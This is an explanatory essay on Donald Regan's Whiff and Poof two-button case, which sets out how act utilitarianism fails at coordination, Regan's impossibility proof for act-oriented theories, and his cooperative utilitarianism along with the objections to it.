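# Whiff and Poof: Donald Regan's coordination problem for act utilitarianism

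## The two-button case and the properties it tests

Whiff and Poof are two imaginary agents in an example from moral philosophy. Each has a button he can push or leave alone. Even if each does exactly what act utilitarianism requires of him, together they can produce a worse result than they could have achieved. Donald H. Regan, a philosopher and law professor at the University of Michigan, built *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) around the case.

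Utilitarians hold that morality is at bottom about producing good consequences, but they disagree about what to judge by its consequences. Act utilitarians judge each individual act. As Eggleston (2014) defines the view in *Act utilitarianism*, an act is right if and only if nothing else the agent could have done would have led to more overall well-being. Rule utilitarians first look for the system of rules whose general acceptance would do the most good, and count an act as right if those rules permit it. Utilitarian generalizers, a related group, ask what would happen if everyone in the same position did the same thing. Bentham and Sidgwick wrote before anyone drew these distinctions sharply. According to Eggleston, rule utilitarianism became a well-defined rival only in the 1950s, and the label "act-utilitarianism" dates from 1959.

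By 1980 Regan thought the debate had reached a stalemate because two different intuitions, both compelling, pass under the name of utilitarianism. One is that each person should do the best he can in his circumstances, and the other is that any group should do the best it can in its circumstances. In his book, he asks whether a single theory can respect both.

### What a utilitarian theory ought to guarantee

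Regan defines act utilitarianism (AU) as the view that an act is right if and only if its consequences are at least as good, under the circumstances, as those of any other act open to the agent. He takes no position on which consequences are good. The circumstances include what other people do, so in the example, which act is right for each agent depends on what the other does.

Regan treats AU as an objective theory, so its requirements depend on the facts and not on what the agent believes. If Whiff expects Poof to push and Poof does not, the right act for Whiff is the one with the best consequences given that Poof does not push. Regan says that an agent "satisfies" a theory by doing what it in fact requires, which is different from accepting it or trying to follow it. An agent can satisfy AU by luck, or without having heard of it. Some philosophers instead judge a theory by what happens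 when people believe in it. Regan prefers to study satisfaction because one can prove things about it, and because difficulties in applying a theory seem to him to call for rules of thumb and not for a different theory. His results therefore do not directly show how a society of well-meaning, fallible act utilitarians would get on.

With these terms he defines three properties that a theory may have.

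- **PropAU**: any agent who satisfies the theory produces the best consequences he can produce in his situation.
- **PropCOP**: if everyone satisfies the theory, everyone together produces the best consequences that any pattern of behaviour could produce.
- **Adaptability**: the agents who satisfy the theory, however many they are, produce the best consequences they can as a group, given what everyone else does.

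PropAU expresses the intuition about individuals and PropCOP the intuition about groups. (PropCOP is named after COP, a theory discussed below.) Adaptability entails both and is stronger. Suppose that two agents out of three satisfy some theory. PropAU covers each of the two separately, and PropCOP covers only the case where all three comply, so neither addresses how well the two do as a pair. An adaptable theory guarantees that the pair does as well as it can, whatever the third agent does.

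### The case

Whiff and Poof are the only agents in the moral universe, and neither can influence the other's choice. Each number is the value of the overall state of the world.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

What AU requires of Whiff depends on what Poof does. If Poof pushes, Whiff should push too, because that yields 10 instead of 0. If Poof does not push, Whiff should not either, because that yields 6 instead of 0. We can, however, check for each complete pattern of behaviour whether either agent could have done better by changing only his own act.

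| Pattern | Value | If Whiff alone switched | If Poof alone switched | Who satisfies AU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both push | 10 | 0 | 0 | Both |
| Only Whiff pushes | 0 | 6 | 10 | Neither |
| Only Poof pushes | 0 | 10 | 6 | Neither |
| Neither pushes | 6 | 0 | 0 | Both |

In the last row, where neither pushes, each has done the best thing open to him given the other's behaviour. Each has therefore acted rightly according to AU, yet the world is four units worse than it could have been. So AU does not have PropCOP, though it has PropAU more or less by definition. Regan acknowledges that Allan Gibbard published an essentially identical example in 1965 to make the same point in a slightly different context.

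Regan calls a theory "indeterminate" when everyone can satisfy it in several patterns of behaviour whose results differ in value. This differs from the old complaint that AU is hard to apply, which concerns people who try to follow AU and fail. Whiff and Poof do everything AU requires even when their choices produce the outcome worth 6.

When a group produces the best result it can, every member satisfies AU. Suppose that one member of such a group, Smith, did not. Then Smith could do something with better consequences, given how the others behave. But that would also give the group's pattern of behaviour better consequences, and we assumed that no better pattern existed. Universal satisfaction of AU is therefore necessary for the best result, but the bottom row of the table shows that it is not sufficient. Regan complains that both critics and defenders of AU had run these two questions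 together. The critics wrongly believed they had shown that AU sometimes rules out the best result, and the defenders wrongly believed they had shown that AU ensures it.

The argument about Smith assumes that an act's consequences are the difference the act makes, which is how most people read AU. The argument fails if each participant instead gets an equal share of the credit for what a group achieves. Regan imagines 100 agents and two projects, one worth 100 units that needs sixty people and one worth 50 that needs forty. Nobody can join both, so the best arrangement is to split sixty and forty. But on the credit-sharing view, a member of the smaller team gets 50/40, or 1.25 units, and would get 100/61, or about 1.64, by switching to the larger team, even though she isn't needed there and the smaller project would collapse without her. On this view, the forty people on the smaller team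 are acting wrongly even though they are part of the best arrangement.

### Why not simply require the best pattern?

An obvious remedy for AU's letting the pair settle at 6 is to require each agent to do his part in the best pattern for everyone. Regan calls this theory COP, the co-ordinated optimization principle. It requires both Whiff and Poof to push, unconditionally. If both satisfy it, they get 10. Universal satisfaction of COP produces the best pattern whenever there is only one, so COP has PropCOP at least in those cases.

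If Poof does not push, COP still requires Whiff to push, which yields 0, whereas not pushing would have yielded 6. COP therefore does not have PropAU. Krister Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen, in a paper in Campbell and Torpman's collection *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (2024), consider this kind of theory unacceptable when the stakes are high, because it would have each agent do his part even if catastrophe followed. They are more tolerant of it when a futile contribution sacrifices little.

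Adding conditions to COP's rules does not fully repair it. If each agent has the rule "push if the other pushes, and otherwise don't", Whiff no longer loses 6 units when Poof doesn't push. But this pair of rules is just AU, and both agents can follow it by not pushing. Other sets of conditional rules avoid that problem, but a test that looks at universal compliance cannot always choose between them. For example, one set has both agents push whatever the other does, while another has Poof push whatever Whiff does and Whiff push only if Poof does. Both sets yield 10 if both agents comply, so the test cannot separate them. They differ only in what Whiff should do when Poof does not push, which is the case the conditions were supposed to handle. Regan finds this confusion in any sophisticated rule utilitarianism, because the conditions are there to deal with partial compliance but the test for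 choosing among them assumes full compliance.

If a theory is adaptable, the outcome must be worth 10 when both agents satisfy the theory, and 6 when only Whiff satisfies it and Poof does not push his button. Regan then proves that no theory that judges only acts can be adaptable, and offers cooperative utilitarianism as an adaptable alternative.

### Not a Prisoner's Dilemma

The case looks at first like the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game theory puzzle that critics of AU had often used against it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player has one option that serves him at least as well as any other, whatever the other player does, but if both take it, both end up worse off than they might have been. In Bykvist and Jensen's version, mutual cooperation is worth 4 to each player and mutual defection 3, while a lone defector gets 5 and the person he exploits gets 0. Each player does better by defecting,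 whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with 3 each.

This requires the players to want different things, but Whiff and Poof both want the best overall state of the world. Regan shows that no such dilemma can arise under AU. Suppose every agent had an act that satisfied AU regardless of what the others did, and that the pattern in which they all chose those acts was worse than some second pattern. If the agents switch from the second pattern to those acts one at a time, no switch lowers the total value. The first pattern therefore cannot be worse than the second, which contradicts the supposition.

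Concern for the common good removes the Prisoner's Dilemma but may replace it with Whiff and Poof's problem. In Bykvist and Jensen's version, the two players' payoffs total 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect, and 5 if only one cooperates. Two people who care only about the total do best if both cooperate, but if one defects, the other should too, so mutual defection also satisfies AU. Bykvist and Jensen call problems with this structure moral Hi-Lo cases, after a type of coordination game.

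*When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) uses a simple game-theoretic model to show that altruistic preferences can create coordination problems that selfish agents would not have. Regan's numbers can illustrate how if we treat them as totals of welfare, divided between the two agents as follows (Whiff's share comes first).

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 5, 5 | 4, −4 |
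| **Whiff does not push** | −4, 4 | 3, 3 |

A selfish Whiff pushes his button whatever Poof does, because he gets 5 rather than −4 if Poof pushes and 4 rather than 3 if Poof doesn't. A selfish Poof reasons the same way, so both push and the total is 10. If both are perfect altruists, who give each other's welfare the same weight as their own, each cares only about the total, which can be 10, 6 or 0. This is the original case again, and they can get stuck at 6. The 2006 paper also shows that people who care somewhat about others but more about themselves may produce less total welfare than egoists, even without a coordination problem. Both results concern what can happen and don't establish how often it does.

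### How common is the problem?

Regan thought the structure of the two-button case was everywhere in ordinary life, and his model for it was the question of walking on the grass. Critics argued that since one person's crossing does a fine lawn no harm and saves him a little time, AU requires each person to cross, and so the lawn dies. This argument confuses what AU requires of someone when nobody else crosses with what it requires when many others do. In Regan's two-person version, the intact lawn is worth 10, a first crossing does 3 units of damage, a second destroys what is left, and each crossing saves the walker time worth 4. The total is 10 if nobody crosses, 11 if one person does and 8 if both do. Both people therefore satisfy AU only when exactly one of them crosses, which is also the best outcome.

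The critics' worry is stronger when there are more walkers. Suppose there are three, on a lawn worth 20. One crossing does 1 unit of damage, two ruin the lawn, and each crossing again saves 4. The totals for zero, one, two and three crossings are 20, 23, 8 and 12. One person crossing is best and satisfies AU. But everyone crossing also satisfies it, because once the other two have ruined the grass, the third saves 4 by crossing and does no further damage. So AU does not require everyone to cross, but they all satisfy it if they do.

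Regan saw the same pattern in paying taxes, saving resources during a shortage and, with some complications, voting. Bykvist and Jensen add a rescue after an earthquake, in which two people who cannot communicate must both go to the same collapsed building to save anyone, and one building has more people under it. They also describe two neighbouring countries facing a rising sea. If both build seawalls, nobody has to move, which is better than both relocating their people, but if only one builds a wall, the money is wasted. Hayward, in *Doing Our “Best”?*, imagines a generation of idealistic graduates deciding between campaigning for political reform and taking well-paid jobs to give to charity. Reform would do more good if enough of them worked for it. Each gives to charity because they expect too few others to join the campaign, and this is a large part of why reform stays unlikely.

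The economist John Harsanyi, a rule utilitarian, was not persuaded and called tacit coordination problems "rather rare and unimportant". Regan (1985), in *On Preferences and Promises*, replied that Harsanyi had left out a step. Before an agent can do his part in a joint plan, he has to work out who else is doing theirs, and neither an agreement nor a statute can settle that for him. If this step counts as part of the coordination problem, then obeying any general law involves one. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a coordination problem, and there are fewer cases on Harsanyi's view than on Regan's. But Regan's point about law does not depend on what counts. He argued that legal penalties deter a minority, and could not do even that unless most people were already cooperating by obeying.

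## Defences of act utilitarianism and Regan's impossibility proof

If AU already required both agents to push, it would hardly matter how often such cases arise. Several philosophers thought that it did, or that it would among sensible people, and Regan answers their arguments in turn. To succeed, a defence must show that at least one of the two agents violates AU when neither pushes.

### Obviousness and symmetry

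The simplest defence is that both agents should obviously push. They want the same thing, they both know the payoffs, and each knows that the other knows them. J. L. Mackie argued in 1973, about a similar example, that rational people of goodwill would independently choose the acts with the highest combined value, as if they had planned it together.

Regan agrees that pushing is in some sense the obvious thing to do, but points out that Mackie never mentions in his argument what AU requires. If Poof does not push, AU requires Whiff not to push either, however reasonable it was to expect Poof to push. Regan was an act utilitarian when he began the book and says he understands the feeling that AU is plain common sense, but he thinks its defenders need to prove this and that Mackie assumes it.

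A second defence relies on symmetry. Whiff and Poof are in identical positions, so whatever AU requires of one, it must require of the other, and if they act alike, they should both push. But under AU, whether Whiff's act is right depends on its results given what Poof does, not on what would happen if both did the same. Regan changes the numbers to show that these two ways of assessing an act can conflict.

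| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 3 | 4 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 4 | 0 |

The agents are still in identical positions. If they must act alike, they should both push, which produces a total of 3. But then neither satisfies AU, since either could have raised the total to 4 by not pushing. Both satisfy AU only when exactly one of them pushes, which is also the best result. So here AU requires two people in the same position to act differently.

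J. J. C. Smart, another act utilitarian, suggested that in cases like this one each agent should randomize, using the probability that would be best if everyone used it. If each pushes with probability *p*, the expected value is 3*p*² + 8*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 3.2 when *p* is 0.8. That is more than the 3 they get if both push, or the 2.75 they could expect from tossing fair coins, but less than the 4 they get if exactly one pushes.

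Regan also doubts that Smart's advice is really act utilitarian. If Poof pushes with probability 0.8, Whiff can expect 3.2 whether he pushes or not, so he satisfies AU whatever he does. If Poof pushes with any other probability, one of Whiff's two acts is better, and he violates AU by randomizing. AU therefore permits Smart's policy only when the other person is already following it, and even then doesn't require it.

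### Guessing what the other will do

In the original case, Whiff might have no idea what Poof will do and so treat both possibilities as equally likely. Pushing then has an expected value of 5 and not pushing has an expected value of 3, so he pushes. Poof reasons in the same way, and they get 10. If the chances aren't equal and *p* is the probability that Poof pushes, Whiff's pushing has an expected value of 10*p* and his not pushing has an expected value of 6(1 − *p*), so pushing is better whenever *p* is greater than 3/8.

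This looks like good advice for someone who doesn't know what the other agent will do, but what an objective AU requires of Whiff depends on what Poof actually does, not on the odds Whiff had reason to assign. A defender could reply that the equal chances are a real feature of how the agents behave, but nothing in the description of the case supports that.

Regan's other reply is that the method gives the best result here only because of the particular numbers. He offers a third table.

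| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 5 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

If each agent treats the other's two options as equally likely, Whiff expects 7.5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, so he pushes. Poof expects 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing, so he doesn't. He would push only if he thought the chance of Whiff's pushing was above 6/11. The result is worth 5, which is half the best possible result and less than they would have got if neither had pushed. Neither agent satisfies AU, because either could have improved the result by switching. Poof could avoid this by working out that Whiff's calculation will lead him to push, but then he is no longer treating Whiff's options as equally likely.

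### Perfect act utilitarians

Another defence assumes that Whiff knows Poof is an act utilitarian. Whiff reasons that if he pushes, AU will require Poof to push, so Poof will push and they will get 10. If he does not push, AU will require Poof not to push, and they will get 6. AU therefore requires Whiff to push.

Regan thinks this argument confuses two claims about Poof. One is that Poof satisfies AU, meaning that what he actually does is best given what Whiff actually does. The other is that Poof would satisfy AU whatever Whiff did. Suppose neither pushes, and Poof was never going to push. Poof satisfies AU, but if Whiff had pushed, the result would have been 0, not 10. Whiff's reasoning requires the second claim, but the case as Regan describes it supports only the first, even when we consider outcomes in which everyone satisfies AU.

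Regan calls someone a perfect act utilitarian if the second claim is true of them. A defender could stipulate that both agents are perfect, but Regan objects that no human being ever has been. He also finds it hard to make sense of two such agents in one case, because each one's choice would have to determine the other's, even though each chooses only once and neither can influence the other. In a note he considers whether some earlier event might determine both choices. He doubts that this helps, and says it raises the same issues as Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to choose by what an act indicates or only by what it brings about. He admits he has no idea what to say about these issues. Someone who thinks Whiff may treat his own choice as evidence of Poof's could therefore press this defence further, but it would then rest on a different account of an act's consequences from the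 one Regan takes to be standard.

Jan Narveson considered a case in which 1,000 people live under a dictator. At least 500 must rise up spontaneously to overthrow him, and any smaller rising ends in execution. Narveson appealed to the power of example, saying that one person should run through the streets with a gun to start things off. Regan replies that one person's example may not move 499 others, in which case everyone satisfies AU by staying at home. He adds that Narveson's argument succeeds only if it treats all these people as perfect act utilitarians.

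### Agreements

Regan argues that letting Whiff and Poof talk beforehand and agree to push need not help, even if making the agreement loses no utility. When the time comes to act, each should keep the agreement if the other keeps it and break it if the other breaks it. If both break it, they get 6 and both satisfy AU, just as they could without an agreement.

The natural reply is that the agreement gives each agent a reason to expect the other to push. Expectations could matter if people suffered when others let them down, but Regan's numbers rule that out. They could also matter by making the agents more likely to push. Whether an agreement does so depends on what the two people are like, and doesn't follow from their being act utilitarians.

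This is a weaker claim than the one D. H. Hodgson made in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967). Hodgson argued that act utilitarians could not use agreements at all, even if they were rational and knew everything relevant about one another. Each has a reason to keep an agreement only if he expects the other to keep it, and the other's behaviour depends on what he expects the first to do, so neither has a reason to keep it.

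Peter Singer and Mackie replied that if the agreement makes Poof even slightly more likely to push, Whiff has slightly more reason to push, which gives Poof more reason, and so on until both have enough reason. Regan accepts that this refutes Hodgson, because it shows that act utilitarians *can* benefit from agreements, but he denies that it shows they always will. Singer assumed that a listener who has no reason to believe or disbelieve a statement is about equally likely to take it as true or as false, but the listener might just ignore it.

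In Mackie's example, two people are about to collide on a pavement and one calls out "Go to your left!" Regan agrees that this would work on any real street, where people already use speech to communicate. If they did not, the other person would have more reason to think that the speaker was enjoying the sensation in his throat. Past behaviour can also work against an agreement. Regan imagines that Whiff and Poof have both failed to push their buttons once and now agree to push them the second time. The agreement gives each a reason to expect the other to push, but the first failure gives each a reason to expect the other not to, and Singer and Mackie's spiral would amplify both reasons.

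A defender can also argue that Whiff should keep the agreement even if Poof breaks it, because this strengthens people's general trust in agreements. Regan thinks this may be right where people usually keep their agreements. If one person keeps his word where everyone else ignores agreements, he does little for general trust and loses the 6 units he could have secured by not pushing. Everyone in such a society can satisfy AU even though the useful practice of keeping agreements never starts.

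In practice, people generally keep their agreements. Regan answers that if keeping them is useful, a good theory should guarantee that people do so, not rely on it happening by chance. This will persuade only those who already want a theory to guarantee good results for groups. Someone who wants AU only to identify the best act for each person, given how others behave, can accept everything Regan says about agreements and remain an act utilitarian.

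### The proof

A defender who wants the guarantee might add a principle to AU, such as one that people should keep agreements. AU permits both the better and the worse outcome, so an extra principle might select the better one without contradicting AU. Regan's proof is meant to show that no such principle can work if it is only about which acts to do.

Regan calls a theory exclusively act-oriented if whether an agent satisfies it depends only on which act he does, from a list like "push" and "not push", and not on how he decided or what he was trying to do. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a blog post on Regan's book, describes these acts as options that can be specified without mentioning the agent's motive. AU is exclusively act-oriented, and so are the usual forms of rule utilitarianism and utilitarian generalization. A theory that required people to *try* to follow the best rules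 would not be, because someone could satisfy it by trying and still do the wrong act.

Regan's proof begins by making this precise for the two-button case. Whatever Poof does, an exclusively act-oriented theory must pick out at least one of Whiff's two acts, and Whiff satisfies the theory if and only if he does an act it picks out. The same holds for Poof.

1. Assume that some theory T is both adaptable and exclusively act-oriented, and suppose that Poof does not push.
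2. Since T is adaptable, it has PropAU. Whiff can therefore satisfy T only by doing the best he can given that Poof does not push. Pushing yields 0 and not pushing yields 6, so T cannot pick out pushing.
3. Since T is exclusively act-oriented, it must pick out something, and only not pushing is left. So Whiff satisfies T by not pushing, whatever his reasons.
4. By the same argument, Poof satisfies T by not pushing when Whiff does not push.
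5. If neither pushes, then, both satisfy T and the result is worth 6. But an adaptable theory guarantees a result worth 10 when both satisfy it. This is a contradiction, so no such theory exists.

To have PropAU, T must require not pushing when the other agent does not push, and because T is exclusively act-oriented, it can't require anything more. This is why adding principles about acts doesn't help. The proof needs only PropAU and PropCOP, which are together weaker than full adaptability, so it shows that no exclusively act-oriented theory can have both.

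The same reasoning applies to voting, paying taxes and many other cases that utilitarians argue about, as long as there is an inferior outcome in which AU requires each person to do what he does. AU can be indeterminate without meeting this condition. Suppose the outcome is worth 10 if both push and 6 otherwise. If neither pushes, both satisfy AU, but each would also have satisfied it by pushing. A theory that requires everyone to push is adaptable here, so the proof does not apply to this case.

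Requiring agents to use a good method of decision would rescue AU only if the method did more than identify the act that AU requires. Regan imagines a theory that requires each agent to apply an infallible procedure for finding that act and to do what it prescribes. If neither agent pushes, both may have applied the procedure correctly, since AU then requires each not to push.

A theory could also make Whiff's duty depend on how Poof reached his decision, not just on what Poof does. Regan replies by supposing that each agent tosses a coin and doesn't push because it lands tails. An adaptable theory must still require Whiff not to push, given that Poof's coin kept him from pushing. If the theory is also exclusively act-oriented, Whiff satisfies it even though he only tossed a coin. The same is true of Poof, so both satisfy the theory and get 6.

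Regan thinks his proof is less damaging than arguments like Hodgson's would be if they were sound. Those arguments were supposed to show that a theory produces bad results when everyone satisfies it, whereas Regan's proof shows only that a theory about acts cannot guarantee the best results for both individuals and groups. Readers who think that a moral theory should concern only acts can keep that view, but they have to give up either PropAU or PropCOP.

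### Theories that escape the proof

It is easy to invent a theory that escapes the impossibility proof. Regan's example requires each agent to push if the other pushes. If the other does not push, the agent must not push and must think of a number larger than any the other thinks of. If neither pushes, they cannot both satisfy this theory, because they cannot each think of the larger number. They can both satisfy it only by both pushing. If only one of them satisfies it, he does the best he can given what the other does. The theory is therefore adaptable in this case, assuming that the agents' thoughts about numbers do not affect the results. In another version, each agent must instead move his finger further from the button than the other does.

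These theories are not exclusively act-oriented, since whether an agent who does not push satisfies them depends on what else he does. Regan calls them gimmicky and says that similar theories can be constructed that are adaptable in every case. These examples show that his proof does not rule out adaptable theories, but also that adaptability alone does little to recommend a theory. A theory that goes beyond acts needs to require something that serves a purpose, and Regan believes that cooperative utilitarianism (CU) does.

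It is less clear exactly which theories Regan rules out. He says he has no definition of exclusive act-orientation that is both precise and completely general, so he gives an exact condition only for particular cases. Raymond Frey objected in a 1983 review that this leaves it uncertain whether the proof covers every earlier utilitarian theory. His example was R. M. Hare's two-level theory, in which people follow simple principles in everyday life and use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles. Sobel (1985), in *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, agrees that the proof probably does not cover some earlier theories, but points out that it may still be true that none of them had both PropAU and PropCOP. Settling this would require checking each exception. Hare's theory has neither property and does not aim at either. The objection therefore affects how widely Regan can apply his result,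 but not whether the proof is valid.

Sobel also argues that no theory can have both properties if PropCOP is read as being about what would happen if everyone did what the theory requires in the actual circumstances. In Regan's example, suppose that only Whiff pushes, and that each agent would act as he does whatever the other did. Any theory with PropAU must require Whiff not to push and Poof to push. If both had done this, only Poof would have pushed, and the result would still have been 0. But the circumstances would also have changed, so neither would have been satisfying the theory. Regan's PropCOP is about what happens when everyone does satisfy the theory, so Sobel's result does not rule out CU.

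## Cooperative utilitarianism and the objections to it

Regan's own theory, cooperative utilitarianism (CU), directs each agent to cooperate, with whoever else is cooperating, in producing the best consequences possible given what the non-cooperators do. To satisfy CU, an agent must be willing to cooperate and have correct beliefs about the other people involved, as well as do the right thing with his button. These additional requirements are why the impossibility proof does not apply to CU. Regan breaks the requirement to cooperate into five steps.

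1. Be ready to do your part in the best joint plan, whoever else turns out to be taking part.
2. Identify the other agents who are available to cooperate. They must be willing, understand the situation and correctly identify the other cooperators.
3. Ascertain how everyone else is behaving or is disposed to behave.
4. Find the best pattern of behaviour for the cooperators, given what the others do.
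5. Do your part in that pattern.

CU is still an objective theory, because the beliefs it requires depend on the facts. "Ascertaining" something means only forming a correct belief about it, so a lucky guess will do. If nobody else is available to cooperate, the best pattern for the cooperators is the best act for one person, and the agent does what AU requires. Regan compares this agent to Colin Strang's lone volunteer for a lifeboat that takes two people to launch, who can only hold himself ready and wait.

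Regan found the basic idea in a neglected passage of Roy Harrod's article "Utilitarianism Revised". The article is famous for its first refinement of simple utilitarianism, a form of utilitarian generalization. The neglected passage adds a second refinement, for useful practices that people do not generally follow. Harrod says that a person deciding whether to follow such a practice should ask whether it would do enough good if only conscientious people followed it. He expected the objection that people are moral only to varying degrees, and replied that the conscientious are those moral enough to act disinterestedly in the case at hand. Jonathan Harrison, one of the few to notice the passage, dismissed the idea as either circular or self-contradictory. Regan spends two difficult chapters and an appendix arguing against both charges.

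### Cooperation takes more than the right act

To apply CU to the two-button case, Regan adds the assumption that not pushing is in each agent's own interest, whatever the other does. He keeps the values of the outcomes the same.

| Situation | What they do | Value | Who satisfies AU | Who satisfies CU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are willing and well informed, and recognize this in each other | Both push | 10 | Both | Both |
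| Poof is selfish, Whiff follows CU | Neither pushes | 6 | Both | Only Whiff |
| Both are selfish | Neither pushes | 6 | Both | Neither |
| Poof is selfish but wrongly thinks that pushing benefits him, Whiff follows CU | Both push | 10 | Both | Only Whiff |

Both agents satisfy act utilitarianism in every row. When only Poof is selfish, Whiff recognizes that Poof is not available to cooperate and does the best he can by not pushing. When both are selfish, they act the same way as in that case, but neither satisfies cooperative utilitarianism because neither was ready to cooperate.

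In the last row, Poof does what a cooperator would have done, but only because he has misjudged his own interests. Regan denies that this is cooperation. Since Poof is not cooperating, Whiff cannot be cooperating with him, even though Whiff has done everything cooperative utilitarianism requires.

Goodwill is not enough either. Suppose Poof wants the best result but thinks they will get it if he alone pushes. He pushes, and Whiff, who knows what Poof is doing and why, pushes too. They get 10, but Poof would have disapproved of Whiff's pushing if he had known about it. Or suppose Poof understands the payoffs but believes Whiff is selfish and has misjudged his own interests. Poof pushes because he expects Whiff to push by mistake. They get 10 again, but Poof does not think he is cooperating with anyone.

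Similar mistakes are possible about what Whiff believes about Poof's beliefs, and so on at every higher level. Regan requires cooperators to want the best result, understand the situation and know this about each other. They do not need infinitely many beliefs, but they must not have a false belief at any higher level. They must also do the right act, since even a well-informed cooperator's finger can slip, but they do not need an agreement.

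This account resembles David Lewis's analysis of convention, and Regan says that both draw on Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. Lewis and Schelling assume that the players already understand the problem and want to coordinate, but Regan's agent first has to find out which players do.

### The gap in the argument for adaptability

The argument that CU is adaptable seems short. Everyone who satisfies CU is ready to cooperate and identifies the others who satisfy it. They all know what the remaining agents are doing, so they all find the same best pattern of behavior and do their parts in it. They therefore do as well as they can as a group.

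Regan admits that the claim that cooperators identify each other has "an air of sleight-of-hand". Whiff and Poof might both be willing to cooperate, yet each might take the other for a non-cooperator and not push. If cooperative utilitarianism allows this, both can satisfy it and still get only 6, which was the problem with act utilitarianism.

To rule this out, each agent has to check on the other, including whether the other is checking correctly. This checking may be circular or go on forever. Each may also need to know whether the other is going to push. He would then already know enough to apply AU, and CU's apparent advantage would disappear.

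Regan answers with a decision procedure, P, that models in detail how cooperative utilitarianism could work. Each agent must be able to follow P whatever the others do, and any number of agents must be able to follow it at once. P must not be circular or require infinitely many steps. Agents who follow it successfully must identify each other as the cooperators and produce the best result they can as a group.

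Regan builds up to P by showing how other procedures fail. In the first, each agent identifies the others who are willing to cooperate and then does his part in the best plan. But Poof may be willing and still miscalculate, concluding that only Whiff should push. Whiff then follows the procedure perfectly by pushing, and the result is 0, when not pushing would have produced 6. A check for mistakes would catch this one, but Poof can also make a mistake during the check, such as deciding that Whiff has miscalculated. A second check would catch mistakes in the first but not its own. A single check that covered itself would be circular, because whether Whiff should exclude Poof would depend on whether Poof should exclude Whiff.

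Under P, an agent starts by treating everyone else as a possible cooperator and then narrows the group down. In outline, he does the following.

1. Exclude anyone who will break off the procedure improperly or fail to act on his own conclusions.
2. Ascertain what the excluded agents do, and find the best plan for everyone who remains.
3. Check whether anyone who remains has made a mistake so far. If so, exclude him and return to step 2.
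4. If there are no mistakes, check whether any of the others is going back to step 2 anyway. If so, exclude those who are not, and go back too.
5. If nobody is going back, do your part in the current plan.

An agent who satisfies P excludes only people who make a mistake in applying it, so he never excludes anyone else who satisfies it. If Whiff and Poof exclude each other, at least one of them has excluded someone who had not yet made a mistake, and so has not satisfied P. Regan proves in the appendix that everyone who makes a mistake is identified in a finite number of steps. He also points out that the cooperators need to know only that the others will act on their own final conclusions, not whether they will push.

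P does not specify when the agents should stop checking. Suppose Whiff and Poof have made no mistakes and reach step 4. They both follow P correctly if they both stop or both go round again, but they both make a mistake if one stops and the other goes on. This has the same structure as the two-button case, except that the two ways of matching are equally good. Regan concedes that nothing in P explains how the agents stop together, and thinks any plausible consequentialist theory will have some feature like this. His guarantee still holds, since everyone who satisfies P gets the best result, but followers of CU still have to coordinate on when to stop.

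### Could anyone use it?

Nobody could go through all this before every moral decision, and Regan does not expect them to. He suggests that in practice an agent should decide who seems willing to cooperate, predict what the others will do, and do his part in what looks like the best plan. In the two-button case, this can mean simply pushing the button and trusting the other person to see what you see. If both people do this and are right about each other, they have satisfied CU. In a large group, an agent can estimate how many people in each position will cooperate, without identifying them individually.

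Regan admits that people who use this shortcut will satisfy CU less reliably than people who use a good act-utilitarian rule of thumb will satisfy AU. Some of the likely mistakes are harmless, though, such as counting someone as a cooperator when he only behaves like one.

The shortcut is less helpful when several patterns are equally good. If matching is worth 10 whether both push or neither does, two willing agents who cannot communicate may have only an even chance of matching. Regan follows Schelling in suggesting that they look for cues. Two people trying to write the same word, "heads" or "tails", will usually both write "heads", although the payoffs are the same for either word. If there are no cues, it may be better to settle for a lower but certain payoff. Suppose each agent has three options, and they get 2 if both choose the first, 3 if both choose the second or both choose the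 third, and 0 otherwise. If they aim for 3, they have an even chance of matching, so their expected payoff is 1.5. They would do better to choose the first option and get 2. This is sensible advice, but agents who take it have given up on the best possible result, and therefore on satisfying CU.

Sometimes an agent cannot satisfy CU. Poof might be so contrary that he becomes unwilling to cooperate if Whiff believes he is willing, and willing if Whiff believes he is unwilling. Whatever Whiff believes about Poof's willingness will then be false. CU would therefore require Whiff to do something he cannot do, and many philosophers hold that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

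Regan considers two remedies and is not satisfied with either. Agents could exclude anyone with this kind of disposition from the cooperators, but that seems hard on a Poof who does cooperate. Or the theory could require agents to satisfy CU only if they can, but then it would not be adaptable in these cases. He calls the difficulty troublesome but not devastating, because such cases are presumably rare and any plausible adaptable theory would also have to require beliefs about other people.

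### The mad telepath

Adaptability concerns the consequences of the acts that agents choose, such as pushing or not pushing, but not any direct consequences of how they choose them. Regan imagines a mad telepath who monitors Whiff's thoughts and will blow up Macy's department store if he catches Whiff applying CU. Whiff may then do the right thing with his button and still cause a disaster. More commonly, applying CU may take more time and effort than the decision is worth.

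To avoid the objection, CU could require only the act that its reasoning would have led to, and not the reasoning itself, but it would then be another theory about acts. The two selfish agents who do not push would both comply with this revised theory and get 6, because if either had applied CU, he would have found the other unwilling and would not have pushed.

Whiff could instead first use CU to choose a method for deciding about the button. If the telepath punishes Whiff only for applying CU to the button, Whiff will correctly choose another method. But the telepath might also punish Whiff for using CU to choose the method, and using CU to decide how to choose the method faces the same objection.

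Adding "follow CU" to the acts open to each agent does not give AU the advantages of CU either. If Poof selfishly does not push, Whiff gets the same result by following CU as by simply not pushing, so AU permits him to ignore CU. The same is true of Poof if Whiff does not push.

Regan concludes that no theory can guarantee the best results once all consequences count. Theories about acts fail in the two-button case, and any theory that requires more than an act gives a telepath something to punish. He still thinks CU comes closer than any theory about acts, because mad telepaths are rare and little is usually at stake where applying CU does more harm than good. Act utilitarians also need rules of thumb in practice, and a telepath could object to those too. He declines to say that Whiff could use common sense to decide when to abandon CU, since he had refused to let act utilitarians rely on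 pushing being the obvious choice.

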